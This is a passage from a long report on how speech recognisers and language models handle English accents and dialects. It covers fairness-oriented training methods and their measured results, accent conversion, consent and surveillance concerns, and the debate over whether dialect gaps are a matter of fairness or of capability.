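| The South only | 3 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The researchers concluded that choosing the right data matters more than adding data, because 3 million southern requests helped more than 5.5 million from large cities. That is true when comparing the two smaller sets. But the southern requests produced the smallest gap partly because the error rate for mainstream speakers rose from 5.2 to 5.5 per cent. Training on all the data gave the lowest error rate for both groups.

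The gain was smaller on AAE requests from the large cities, where the error rate fell from 6.6 to 6.4 per cent. The classifier selected the AAE requests for both training and testing, so both largely left out speakers whose AAE it tends to miss, probably including people who switch to mainstream English when they talk to their phones.

### Raising the weight of the worst-served group

Researchers can also change the goal of training. Ordinary training adjusts a model to lower its average loss, where loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. The average can fall even when the loss rises for a small group. Suppose the training data consist of 90 American recordings and 10 Scottish ones, and an adjustment lowers the loss by 0.1 on each American recording but raises it by 0.5 on each Scottish one. The total loss falls by 4, so the adjustment counts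 as an improvement in ordinary training.

Group-robust training tries to lower the loss of whichever group has the highest. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) set out the version that speech researchers use in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Each group has a weight, which determines how much its recordings count, and the algorithm updates the weights during training:

new weight = old weight × e^(s × loss) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

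The value of s sets how fast the weights change. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 1 and 2, and s is 0.1. After one update the weights are about 0.475 and 0.525. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, the weights would be 0.27 and 0.73. Normally the loss of the worse-served group falls as its recordings count for more, so its weight grows more slowly.

The method can fail when a large model learns its training examples almost perfectly. Every group's training loss then approaches zero, so the method has no worst group to find, even though one group still fares badly on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues solved this by limiting how closely the model fitted the training data. Accuracy for the worst-served group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

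Group-robust training is more complicated for speech because longer recordings tend to have a higher loss under CTC, the method that picks a letter or a blank for every slice of sound, even if the transcript is good. In *CTC-DRO*, a study of multilingual speech recognisers, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found that group-robust training gave Spanish a large weight because many of its recordings were long, although Spanish was among the best-recognised languages.

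Bartelds and colleagues made two changes. They compared languages on batches with about the same total length of audio, and they divided each group's loss by the group's current weight plus a constant, so that large weights grow more slowly. The error rate for the worst-served language fell in all five sets of languages they tested, by up to 47 per cent, and the average error rate fell by up to 33 per cent. They did not test accents of English, but the same problem could arise there if one group's recordings were long calls and another's were short sentences.

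### A test on 26 accents

Swain, Maji and colleagues (October 2025) applied group-robust training to English accents in *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*. They divided the 40 hours of conversation in the Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus into 26 accent groups, and trained small add-on layers for Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T with several objectives. These included group-robust training, a penalty for overconfident predictions, and a method that favours patterns that hold in every group. Their own method combined all three with ordinary training.

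The table gives the results for the largest version of each system. The average counts every accent equally, and the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates for any accent.

| Further training | Whisper, average WER (%) | Whisper, gap (points) | SeamlessM4T, average WER (%) | SeamlessM4T, gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 114.0 | 65.3 | 52.7 |
| Ordinary | 26.7 | 30.1 | 29.4 | 43.3 |
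| Group-robust | 33.3 | 37.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Overconfidence penalty | 35.7 | 31.5 | 26.3 | 28.5 |
| Patterns that hold in every group | 38.3 | 53.2 | 32.8 | 48.6 |
| Combined | 24.1 | 30.8 | 27.1 | 37.6 |

Ordinary further training accounts for most of the improvement. The combined method lowered Whisper's average error rate by another 2.6 points but did not narrow the gap. It had the lowest average error rate at all five Whisper sizes, but a wider gap than ordinary training at four of them. On SeamlessM4T, the overconfidence penalty alone produced a lower average error rate and a smaller gap than the combined method. Group-robust training alone gave Whisper a higher average error rate than ordinary training at every size.

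Swain and colleagues also report a 58.7 per cent improvement over the original Whisper, but the original did oddly badly in their test. A gap of 114 points means that at least one accent had an error rate above 100 per cent, which suggests that Whisper was inserting a lot of text. The small version of Whisper had an error rate of 67.8 per cent before further training, while ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) measured about 30 per cent for it on the same corpus in *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All*. The 9.7 per cent improvement over ordinary further training is the safer figure.

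The combined method lowered Whisper's errors for every accent. With SeamlessM4T it helped almost every group, but not speakers of Indian English or people whose first language was Urdu. Swain and colleagues suggest that the original training data contained too little of these accents. Error rates for Romanian and Italian speakers differed by nearly 20 points, although the two languages are closely related. Each accent had an average of an hour and a half of speech, so a few unusual speakers could explain this difference.

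### Narrowing the gap by making others worse

A gap between two groups can shrink because the worse-served group improves or because the other group gets worse. Swain, van Zee and Søgaard (2024) report an example of the second in *On Mitigating Performance Disparities in Multilingual Speech Recognition*. They trained Whisper further on European Parliament speeches in 16 languages. Group-robust training cut the average gap between men and women to 0.2 points, from 0.6 with ordinary further training. The men's error rate stayed at 10.5 per cent, while the women's rose from 9.9 to 10.3. Combining several add-on layers lowered the error rates to 10.0 per cent for men and 9.4 for women, but left the gap at 0.6 points. Someone who values equality for its own sake might prefer group-robust training, while someone who cares most about the worse-served group would prefer the combination.

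ElGhazaly and colleagues found that the best method also depends on the recordings. They trained the small version of Whisper on Fair-Speech in several ways and measured the gap between men and women. Ordinary further training did best on other Fair-Speech recordings, cutting the gap from 8.2 points to 3.2, but the results were quite different on the Edinburgh recordings of accented conversation.

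| Further training on Fair-Speech | Women, WER (%) | Men, WER (%) | Absolute gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1 | 31.3 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary | 39.1 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| Equal numbers of men's and women's recordings | 26.3 | 29.1 | 2.8 |
| Matching male and female versions of a sentence, low weight | 36.8 | 37.7 | 0.9 |
| Matching male and female versions of a sentence, higher weight | 26.3 | 29.1 | 2.8 |

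The version with the smallest gap made 6 more errors per 100 words for men, the group it was meant to help. The two versions that reduced errors for everyone had the widest gaps. ElGhazaly and colleagues therefore recommend checking both the size of the gap and how much the worse-served group improved.

The study concludes that no single method suits every case. Its experiment supports this, but doesn't isolate the effect of the methods. The two versions that did badly on unfamiliar recordings used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) 100 times higher than the others, so they may have done badly because training changed them too much, regardless of the fairness method. The study also measured only gender gaps, so it cannot show which method would best narrow a gap between accents.

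### Teaching a language model to write in dialect

A language model that understands a dialect does not necessarily write it well. Painter and colleagues trained Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models on about 20 million tokens (short pieces of text) in 18 varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English. The text came from the International Corpus of English, which covers speech and writing from many countries. They then trained the models to follow instructions in standard English. The table shows the models' scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and on a version of GLUE converted to AAE by rules.

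| Model | Standard, before (%) | Standard, after (%) | AAE, before (%) | AAE, after (%) | Gap, before (points) | Gap, after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 65.6 | 12.3 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 43.7 | 10.0 | 7.1 |

All three gaps shrank, but only Qwen became much better at the AAE tasks. Llama's gap shrank mainly because its standard English score fell, and Gemma became worse at both AAE and standard English. Training on a small corpus can overwrite some of what a model already knew, and these models recovered only part of the loss.

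Painter and colleagues trained the models to write in Australian, Indian or Northern British English, using answers that the rule-based converter Multi-VALUE had rewritten in each variety. In a final stage, they used one of three methods to strengthen the dialect. Two of these rewarded answers in which software detected more grammatical features from eWAVE. The final stage visibly changed the writing but had little effect on the scores for understanding.

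Two native or near-native speakers of each variety then compared answers from the Llama models without knowing which model wrote which. Excluding ties, they judged the dialect-trained model more dialectal than the ordinary one in 84 per cent of comparisons for Indian English, 87 per cent for Northern British English and 48 per cent for Australian English. When they compared the three final methods, the method with the highest feature score seemed the least dialectal. The method that learned from pairs of answers, one standard and one in dialect, did best for Indian and Northern British English.

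Adding more dialect features does not necessarily make a response better. One model wrote "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating" in its Indian English, and another referred to "me core values" in its Northern British English. A customer might find such answers insulting. Painter and colleagues acknowledge that dialect text generated by rules can reproduce stereotypes.

There is little evidence about what speakers want. Painter and colleagues argue that people should have the option of a reply in their own variety, though not everyone needs one. They did not survey speakers. The chatbot ratings that De Timmerman and colleagues cite suggest that many AAE speakers would not want a reply in AAE. David Green, an AAE specialist on the Howard project, told Heldreth that AAE belongs to a community and is not something people always want to share. It is much clearer that speakers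 want to be understood. "You shouldn't have to code-switch when you talk to your personal devices," Lucretia Williams, who leads the project, told Washingtonian.

A setting that users control would meet both wishes. The model would accept any variety and reply in standard English unless someone asked for another. It would not need to infer anyone's background from their writing, which it could easily get wrong.

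### Converting the speaker's accent

Accent conversion software changes the speaker's voice instead of requiring the listener or the recogniser to adapt. Companies such as Sanas and Krisp sell it to call centres. In 2025 Teleperformance, one of the largest call-centre operators, began using Sanas's software on calls its staff in India handle.

The software runs between the agent's microphone and the phone line. It identifies the speech sounds the agent is making and generates new audio of those sounds with, for example, an American pronunciation. It is meant to keep the agent's pitch and tone, and it must finish within a fraction of a second so that the conversation does not stall.

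Sellers of accent-conversion software argue that customers understand call-centre agents more easily and abuse them less when the agents use it. An agent who would otherwise have to imitate an American accent for eight hours may well prefer the software. The same technique could in principle convert a caller's accent before the sound reaches a speech recogniser, so the company would not have to retrain the recogniser.

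The main objection to accent conversion is that it treats the speaker's accent as the problem. It automates what Liang and Wassink's participants did when they put on a "white voice" for their devices. Conversion saves agents that effort, but their accent still has to change, and customers who are hostile to Indian accents get what they want. It matters a great deal whether agents can refuse, because an employer that requires the software makes a standard accent a condition of the job.

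Accent conversion software also has to identify the speaker's sounds before it can replace them, so it has much the same difficulty with unfamiliar accents as a speech recogniser does. If it mistakes a vowel, the customer hears the wrong word in a clear American accent, which may be harder to notice than an unfamiliar pronunciation of the right word. Conversion also leaves grammar unchanged, so it would do little to help listeners who are unfamiliar with sentences such as "she happy". Researchers could measure the benefit by having listeners transcribe the same calls with and without conversion and comparing the errors for each accent.

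### Consent, ownership and surveillance

Better recognition requires recordings of people whom technology companies have often served badly, some of whom have good reason to distrust those companies. *AI and HU*, Flannery's article in Howard's magazine, describes how Howard's team tried to earn their trust with payment, public discussion and newsletters updating participants on the project. This gave people more say than they have over posts and articles that developers take from the web.

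Howard's control of the recordings also limits who benefits from them. While access is restricted to Google and researchers at historically Black institutions, Apple and Amazon customers gain nothing. Researchers elsewhere cannot check whether training on the recordings works, although those at the eligible institutions could publish such a test. Open release would spread the benefit, but Howard could not then stop uses that participants would oppose.

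Few technical researchers have given speakers this kind of control. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) reviews 44 papers on speech and language technology for AAE speakers and similar groups. None of the 31 papers from machine learning and language processing let a community define what fairness should mean. Cunningham and colleagues propose that speakers take part at every stage, from choosing the problem to checking the finished system.

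More accurate speech recognition can harm the people it is meant to help. Cunningham and colleagues list surveillance and policing among the settings where recognition errors can endanger AAE speakers. A correct transcript reduces the risk that police act on words nobody said, but it also makes monitoring easier. A prison that records phone calls can search thousands of them once software transcribes them reliably. Poor recognition does not reliably protect AAE speakers, since a garbled transcript can bring suspicion on an innocent caller. Limits on who may record and search the calls would address the danger more directly than leaving the errors in place.

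Tools that select training data carry a similar risk. Google's classifier picked out AAE speakers to improve the service they receive, but the same software could help a landlord screen callers or an advertiser sort them by race. Painter and colleagues give a similar warning about models that recognise dialect in text. Howard can decide who trains on its recordings, but it would need specific licence terms to control what a company's customers do with the improved recogniser.

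## Is handling dialects well a question of fairness or of capability?

Handling dialects well is a question of both fairness and capability, and the balance depends on how the software fails. More capable models make fewer mistakes in interpreting dialects, but their judgments of dialect speakers are not reliably less harsh. Improving a model also does not settle who should have to put up with the remaining errors. Whether a developer classifies an accent test as a test of fairness or of capability can determine whether the public sees the result.

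### The case for capability

On the capability view, a dialect is an unfamiliar kind of input, like a bad phone line or legal jargon. Every recogniser handles some inputs worse than others, and few people would call it unfair that a caller beside a motorway gets a worse transcript. The remedy is a stronger model trained on more varied speech, and engineers would do the same work whether or not anyone called the gap unfair.

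Many gaps also have causes other than dialect. Whisper's error rate for Indian speakers was highest on requests full of bank names and account numbers, and the Indian word-guessing games were harder partly because players had to describe Western celebrities. Part of the gap may therefore come from a harder test rather than from the software treating a group unfairly.

In the AppTek calls, recognisers made more errors for British speakers than for African American speakers, and language models predict British forms less well than American forms. If every error gap counts as unfair, the word applies to a London barrister whose words a recogniser gets wrong as well as to a tenant whom a landlord rejects for sounding Black, and it no longer helps anyone pick out the second case.

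### The case for fairness

People who call the gaps unfair accept that the gaps have technical causes, but ask how those causes arose and who suffers from them. Developers choose the sources of their training data, and common filters discard African American English text more often than mainstream text. Developers also choose the benchmarks, few of which deliberately include a range of accents.

An accent can cause errors in every call a speaker makes, whereas a noisy line affects only one. Many of the worst-served speakers have already been penalised for their speech, through lower school marks, refused tenancies and faulty court records, so an extra error may harm them more than it would harm someone who hasn't. Developers have had published evidence of the gaps since at least 2017. On this view, if a company knows of the problem and could reduce it with a modest amount of extra data but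 does nothing, it has decided whom to serve.

### When does an error become disrespect?

Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, develop this position in full. They start from two senses of "discriminate": the neutral sense of telling things apart, which any system that learns from examples has to do, and the sense of treating people wrongly. Most of their argument concerns how the first can turn into the second.

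Part of Choi and Choi's answer is compounding injustice, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's idea that a harm is worse when it builds on an earlier injustice to the same people. A recogniser that keeps failing AAE speakers adds to the barriers that schools and employers have already put up. The other part is disrespect. Choi and Choi hold that if a system is 95 per cent accurate for standard speakers and 70 per cent accurate for AAE speakers, and the difference persists, it signals that some voices matter less, even if nobody intends it to.

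They then ask what kind of trait speech is. They consider discrimination most dangerous when it is based on a trait that others notice at once and a person cannot change, such as race. It is less dangerous for traits that people can change with difficulty, such as education, and least dangerous for temporary ones, such as a hoarse voice. Accents fall between the first two kinds, because listeners hear them immediately and few speakers can drop them without effort or a loss of identity.

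Choi and Choi argue that errors by speech systems do a kind of harm that other algorithmic errors do not, because speech takes time. They call this harm "temporal taxation". If one person orders a pizza by voice in 30 seconds and another has to repeat themselves for three minutes, both get the pizza, so a test that counts completed orders would show no gap. Interruptions also break up what people are trying to say, until a complaint about a bill is reduced to a few shouted keywords. Callers have to follow the system's pace, because they cannot ask it to listen differently.

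Choi and Choi estimate that errors could add two to three minutes to an AAE speaker's five-minute service call, at 10 to 15 seconds per error. That implies 12 extra errors, which is close to what the 3-point gap in the AppTek calls would produce if the caller talked for half of the call at 150 words a minute, or about 375 words. But callers don't correct every wrong word, and many errors do no harm, so the real delay with a current recogniser is probably shorter. Choi and Choi did not time any calls. They also estimate that a professional who uses voice software 20 times a day loses more than 180 hours a year, but that figure uses the top of their range of 30 to 45 minutes a day. At 30 minutes, the total would be about 120 hours.

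The weakest part of the argument is the definition of disrespect. Choi and Choi say that it occurs when people count only as examples of a category and not as individuals. That describes a model that rates the writer of an AAE tweet as lazy, but not a recogniser that transcribes "be" as "is", because the recogniser has drawn no conclusion about the speaker. Any disrespect in a transcription error has to come from the people who built, tested or bought the recogniser.

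### Developers as makers of language policy

Markl and McNulty supply that missing part in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*. Linguists use "language policy" to mean how people habitually speak, what they believe about different ways of speaking, and any attempt to change either, including laws about official languages. Much of it is unwritten, so a company makes language policy for its users when it decides which varieties its recogniser will support and which recordings to test it on. Markl and McNulty call the people who make these decisions "language policy arbiters".

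They illustrate this with a story from a 2019 book by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. In 2015 a researcher working on Siri asked a supervisor why Apple was developing support for Singaporean English but not for AAE. "Well, Apple products are for the premium market," the supervisor replied. Markl and McNulty connect this to Koenecke and colleagues' test, in which Apple's recogniser had the highest error rate for Black speakers. But it also had the highest rate for white speakers, so the supervisor's attitude can't fully explain the result. The story is better evidence of how a company may choose its priorities than of how those choices affected Siri's accuracy.

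Markl and McNulty also discuss benchmarks such as TIMIT, a collection of American speech from the late 1980s with 630 speakers, most of them employees of Texas Instruments in Dallas. Its makers covered eight regional dialects but did not set out to include AAE, and they probably did not expect anyone to be using it thirty years later. Markl and McNulty do not blame the makers, but they argue that researchers who still use such collections as benchmarks in the 2020s are choosing whose speech can be misrecognized without anyone noticing.

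Their most important claim is that inaction is also a policy. If nobody decides which varieties to include, the prestigious one is favoured by default, because it dominates the available recordings. A defender of the capability view could reply that every developer leaves out most of the world's varieties and can't be to blame for all of them. That reply works for a university laboratory with one small grant, but it is weaker for Apple, Google or Microsoft, which also sell their recognisers to other companies and so pass their omissions on.

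Standard language ideology explains why such omissions rarely feel like choices. A developer who thinks of mainstream US English simply as English will see testing on it as testing on everybody. Markl and McNulty add that the ideology can persist even when error rates are equal. Software trained on interviews with successful applicants learns what past employers considered professional speech. It may apply that standard to all applicants alike, but only some of them have been coached to speak that way.

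### Two papers from 2026

Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, extend this analysis to the later stages of development. They list places where a policy can go unnoticed, including transcription rules that impose standard spelling, scoring that assumes a single correct transcript, and voice systems that fall back to English when someone speaks an unsupported variety. They also separate three harms: misrecognition, misinterpretation of what the speaker meant in context, and the mistrust that builds up after repeated failures. The list is useful for anyone auditing a product. Their example of a gap, with error rates of 5 per cent for standard American English and 35 per cent for AAE, is much wider than the one Koenecke and colleagues measured, which was 19 per cent for white speakers and 35 per cent for Black speakers.

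*AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) applies similar ideas to language models. World Englishes is the study of how English differs around the world, especially in former British colonies. Ugwuanyi calls language models "ideological actors" and examines how standard language ideology also operates when people rate a model's answers. Many of these raters live in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines. In a 2022 study that Ugwuanyi cites, such workers said that strict quality rules based on Western norms led them to edit out their own English.

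Ugwuanyi also interprets the lower scores on AAE reasoning questions as a sign that models treat the variety as deviant. The scores don't support that interpretation, because a model may get a planning question wrong in AAE without judging the wording. Showing that models judge the variety would require tests that measure such judgments.

The paper's best example involves people rather than software. In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham posted that an email must have come from ChatGPT because it contained the word "delve". Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed. One pointed out that foreign students already face suspicion of cheating. The Guardian had suggested that ChatGPT picked up the word from African workers who helped train it. Ugwuanyi checked a large collection of online news and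 found that "delve into" rose from about 1.5 uses per million words before 2023 to 4.7 in 2023. The phrase was most common in Asian countries such as Malaysia and India, not in Nigeria. This weakens the Guardian's explanation but does not refute it, because the newspaper was writing about business English and the collection contains news.

A Nigerian student can be wrongly suspected of using AI even when no recogniser or chatbot has made a mistake. As models write formal English more fluently, readers become more likely to mistake a Nigerian's formal English for a machine's. Greater capability doesn't help the student, and might make the problem worse.

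### A difference in quality of service

A third position refuses the choice. OpenAI took it in 2024 when it listed accents among the risks of its first model that could hold a spoken conversation. Models may perform differently for people with different accents, it wrote in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), and this can lead to a difference in quality of service. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks at launch.)

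A gap in error rates between dialects can be both a technical problem and a problem of distribution, like low water pressure in one district. Engineers can explain why the pressure is low and how to raise it, but they can't decide on engineering grounds alone whether that district should wait another five years while the company improves the supply elsewhere. Similarly, a person can consider a gap in error rates a technical shortcoming without thinking that this excuses it.

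### What each view predicts

If handling dialects well were purely a matter of capability, gaps should shrink as models improve, without special effort. The evidence is mixed. Larger versions of Whisper narrowed the absolute gap between second-language and native readers but increased the relative gap, and Metzger and colleagues found no significant narrowing over time in most of their datasets.

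If the fairness view is right, errors will fall most heavily on groups already stigmatised for their speech. This is true within the United States, where Black speakers had the highest error rate with every recogniser in Ginjala and colleagues' test. The pattern does not hold across countries, since British callers had higher error rates than African American ones in the AppTek calls, despite the prestige of British speech. The samples were small, but if the ranking holds, distance from the American speech that dominates the training data explains it better than stigma does.

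Google's voice-search experiment is more helpful than either trend because it fits both views. Adding AAE requests to the training data lowered the error rate for AAE speakers in the South without raising it for mainstream speakers. The fix was technical, which fits the capability view, but it was possible only because somebody had built a tool to look for AAE, as Markl and McNulty would expect.

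The capability view best fits the evidence on language models answering questions. OpenAI's o1 lost far less accuracy than GPT-4o when the ReDial questions were in African American English, probably because of a general improvement in reasoning rather than any effort to support the dialect. There may still be a hidden disadvantage of the kind Choi and Choi describe, since having models first restate each question in standard English made their answers better but slower.

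In Hofmann and colleagues' experiments, however, larger models had stronger covert stereotypes, even though they predicted AAE text better and showed less open prejudice. Ugwuanyi reports that in Fleisig and colleagues' study of ChatGPT, replies to other varieties contained 19 per cent more stereotyping, 25 per cent more demeaning content and 9 per cent more failures of comprehension than replies to standard English. The relative increase was therefore larger for stereotyping and demeaning content than for failures of comprehension.

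Defenders of the capability view can argue that fair judgment is a skill too. A hiring model that marks down a good answer because it is in AAE is bad at recognising good answers, and a better model would not do this. The argument is partly right, but it assumes that developers have an unbiased standard to train the model towards. Human interviewers favour people with standard accents, so a model that learned to match their ratings more closely would become more biased while appearing more capable by that measure.

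Hickman and colleagues found no meaningful bias in interview scores against applicants with poor transcripts. This counts against the fairness view, because it suggests that unequal error rates do not necessarily compound into unequal chances for applicants.

### Equal errors, enough accuracy or priority for the worst served

Someone who agrees that a gap is unfair still has to say what would be fair. Political philosophers have three main answers. Under equality, the difference between groups should be as small as possible. Under sufficiency, everybody should reach an adequate minimum, and differences above it are acceptable. Under priority, improvements for whoever is worst off get extra weight, however well anyone else is doing.

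The choice of product depends on whether handling dialects well is treated as a question of fairness or of capability. The table applies each answer to the four recognisers whose fairness on Fair-Speech depended heavily on the measure, using word error rates for Black and white speakers.

| Principle | Rule for choosing a recogniser | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Smallest gap between the two groups | Whisper Large v3 (10.2 and 9.4 per cent) |
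| Sufficiency | At most 10 per cent errors for each group | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B (8.5 and 2.8 per cent) |
| Priority | Lowest error rate for the worse-served group | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B (8.5 and 2.8 per cent) |

Sufficiency depends on where the limit is set. At 11 per cent, Whisper would also pass, and the principle would give no reason to prefer either system. At 5 per cent, none of the four would pass. The right limit also varies with the task, because errors that are tolerable in a shopping list would not be in a list of drug doses. For judging whether a system meets an adequate minimum, the share of unusable transcripts is a better starting point than the average error rate. In Koenecke and colleagues' interviews, that share differed between Black and white speakers far more than average error rates did.

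Choi and Choi's proposal to measure how long people take to finish a task fits sufficiency well. "Nobody should need more than two attempts" is a standard that users can understand and companies can test. It also reflects the effort people spend, which word error rate does not measure.

### Levelling down

When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out part of the audio as a stress test, the groups' error rates became more alike only because everyone's transcripts became much worse. By that measure, a company could make its service more equal by blanking out parts of its customers' calls.

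If equality is valuable in itself, then a change that makes people more equal by making some worse off and nobody better off is an improvement in at least one respect. Critics of equality find this absurd, because they don't see how a change that is good for no one can be better in any respect. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies it to machine learning, arguing that researchers adopted strict equality as the default meaning of fairness with little discussion of whether it was justified, and that they often reach equal performance by making results worse for the better-served group.

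In speech research, one training method nearly equalised men's and women's error rates on European Parliament speeches by raising the women's. But improving results for one group need not worsen them for another. Google's extra AAE requests did not worsen results for mainstream speakers, and Markl and McNulty cite a 2021 study in which adding women's voices to a training set with too few of them lowered women's error rates without raising men's.

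Most defenders of equality also value other things, so they can reply that blanking out the audio is better in one respect, equality, but much worse overall, and that nobody should do it. The philosopher Brown, whom *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* cites, adds that critics must explain what it means for one outcome to be better than another "in a respect" before their objection has any force.

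The second reply depends on what the transcripts are for. A person dictating a letter gains nothing when someone else's dictation gets worse, but two applicants for the same job are competing. If the software gets 10 per cent of one applicant's words wrong and 4 per cent of the other's, the first may lose the job because of the difference. Equal errors at 10 per cent would make the contest fairer, and lowering the first applicant's errors to 4 per cent would be better still. Where that isn't possible, an employer might use neither transcript and have someone listen to both recordings, which is a kind of levelling down that few would find absurd.

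Giving priority to the speakers served worst seems the best guide for dictation, captions and voice assistants, since it never requires harming one group to narrow the gap. The case for equality is stronger in hiring, grading and courtrooms, where people's results are compared with one another.

### Does it matter that people can change how they speak?

Many speakers can avoid errors by adapting how they speak, and nearly all the participants in Mengesha and colleagues' diary study had done so. A disadvantage that people can escape with little effort is arguably less unfair than one that nobody can escape. Everyone adapts a little to machines, by speaking clearly or avoiding sarcasm, and it would be odd to call that unjust.

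The argument is weaker when adapting is hard. Choi and Choi note that a speaker who adapts must watch their own pronunciation and wording throughout, which a speaker of the standard doesn't have to do. Adapting is also harder for some people than others. An AAE speaker who grew up using mainstream English at school may switch easily, while someone who learned English at thirty usually can't remove the accent of their first language.

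Even if speakers can change how they talk, that doesn't settle whether they or the developers should adapt. People can change their religion, but American employment law still protects it because employers have no business demanding the change. Choi and Choi compare speech software with buildings. Architects now design for wheelchairs from the start instead of waiting for each visitor to ask for a ramp, and Choi and Choi want developers to treat dialects the same way. The comparison is imperfect, since a ramp serves nearly every wheelchair while each new variety needs its own recordings. But it rightly shifts attention to whether the developer or the speaker can remove the problem more easily. A developer can improve a recogniser once for everyone who speaks a variety, while its speakers would otherwise have to deal with the problem on every call.

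People also adapt to each other. A Glaswegian and a Texan on the phone each slow down and rephrase until they understand each other. Choi and Choi complain that with a speech recogniser, only the speaker adjusts. A system that asked "did you say ten or tin?" when its confidence was low would do some of the adjusting, even if it were no more accurate on the first attempt.

### Where developers file accent tests

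OpenAI listed its accent test for GPT-4o among the model's safety evaluations, under the heading "Disparate performance on voice inputs", next to tests of whether the model would copy people's voices or produce violent speech. OpenAI used its own speech generator to read out four sets of standard tasks: trivia, exam questions, common-sense reasoning and predicting how a passage ends. It used three of the product's own voices and 27 voices from English speakers from a wide range of countries. GPT-4o scored slightly but not significantly worse with the 27 voices, and its refusals of harmful requests did not vary with the voice.

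OpenAI published the test because it was filed under safety, but the test was not demanding. OpenAI compared the 27 voices as a group with its own voices, so the average could hide a poor result for one accent. The generated speech had no background noise or cross-talk, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledged. The voices read existing questions aloud, so the test covered accent but not dialect grammar.

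The same card also addresses misjudgment. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse questions such as how intelligent a speaker is, and to answer questions about accent cautiously, such as by saying that someone sounds British. Correct responses to such requests rose from 60 to 84 per cent. This result covers judgments that a user asks for, but it doesn't show whether accent affects GPT-4o's advice when nobody mentions it, the kind of bias that matched-guise tests look for.

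By contrast, OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), which launched three voice products for software developers in May, presents the ability to cope with regional pronunciation as something a good live translator needs. Its safety section covers misuse, privacy and telling people that they are talking to an AI.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) accompanied the voice models that became the default in ChatGPT in July. Its tests cover how the models respond to topics such as self-harm, illegal activity, hate and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Testers who tried to break the models also checked whether they would identify speakers or their sensitive traits. The card reports no comparison of accents or dialects. OpenAI may have run one without publishing it, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a later card for a successor, GPT-Live-1.1. Still, readers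 of the July card cannot tell whether the new models served Scottish or Indian callers as well as American ones, whereas the 2024 card at least showed that someone had checked.

Some of the tests for GPT-Live used real recordings from people who had agreed to share them, which are a better basis for an accent test than generated voices. But OpenAI removes personal details from such recordings, and Markl and McNulty point out that companies can't reliably infer a user's accent or race. To report results by accent, a company would have to recruit speakers who describe their own backgrounds. It is more likely to pay for this if it sees the accent gap as a risk than if it sees handling accents as one feature among many.

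### Who has to fix a failure?

On the capability view, the developer fixes a gap when doing so is worth the cost. That works well for Indian English, which has many speakers and a large call-centre industry, but badly for varieties whose speakers are few or poor, as the remark about Apple's premium market suggests. On the fairness view, the developer owes a decent service to everyone it invites to use the product, even groups that don't bring in enough money to cover the cost of serving them. The law enforces only parts of that duty, mostly after somebody has lost a job or a promotion.

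Markl and McNulty doubt that companies will ever have enough reason to serve small groups, and propose treating speech data as public infrastructure, like roads. Iceland and Estonia have paid for open collections and models for their national languages, and the Welsh government works with universities and businesses toward the same goal for Welsh. Unlike those languages, AAE and Newcastle English have no government to promote them, but a public body could still fund a collection, much as Google funded Howard University's, and put fewer limits on who may use it.

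Cunningham and colleagues want the affected communities to help design and evaluate the systems. Choi and Choi go further and call it extraction when a company uses AAE recordings to make its product more robust for everyone but still serves AAE speakers poorly. Markl and McNulty raise a difficulty with volunteer projects that also applies to both proposals. Such projects shift work onto people who already have the worst service, and those people may disagree about whether they want their speech in these systems at all.

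A bank or hospital that buys a speech recogniser can't retrain it, and has little influence over how a vendor such as Google or Microsoft does. Before signing the contract, it can test the product on recordings of its own callers, grouped by accent. It can also make it easy for anyone the software fails to reach a member of staff. The buyer can do both without deciding whether the fault is one of fairness or capability.
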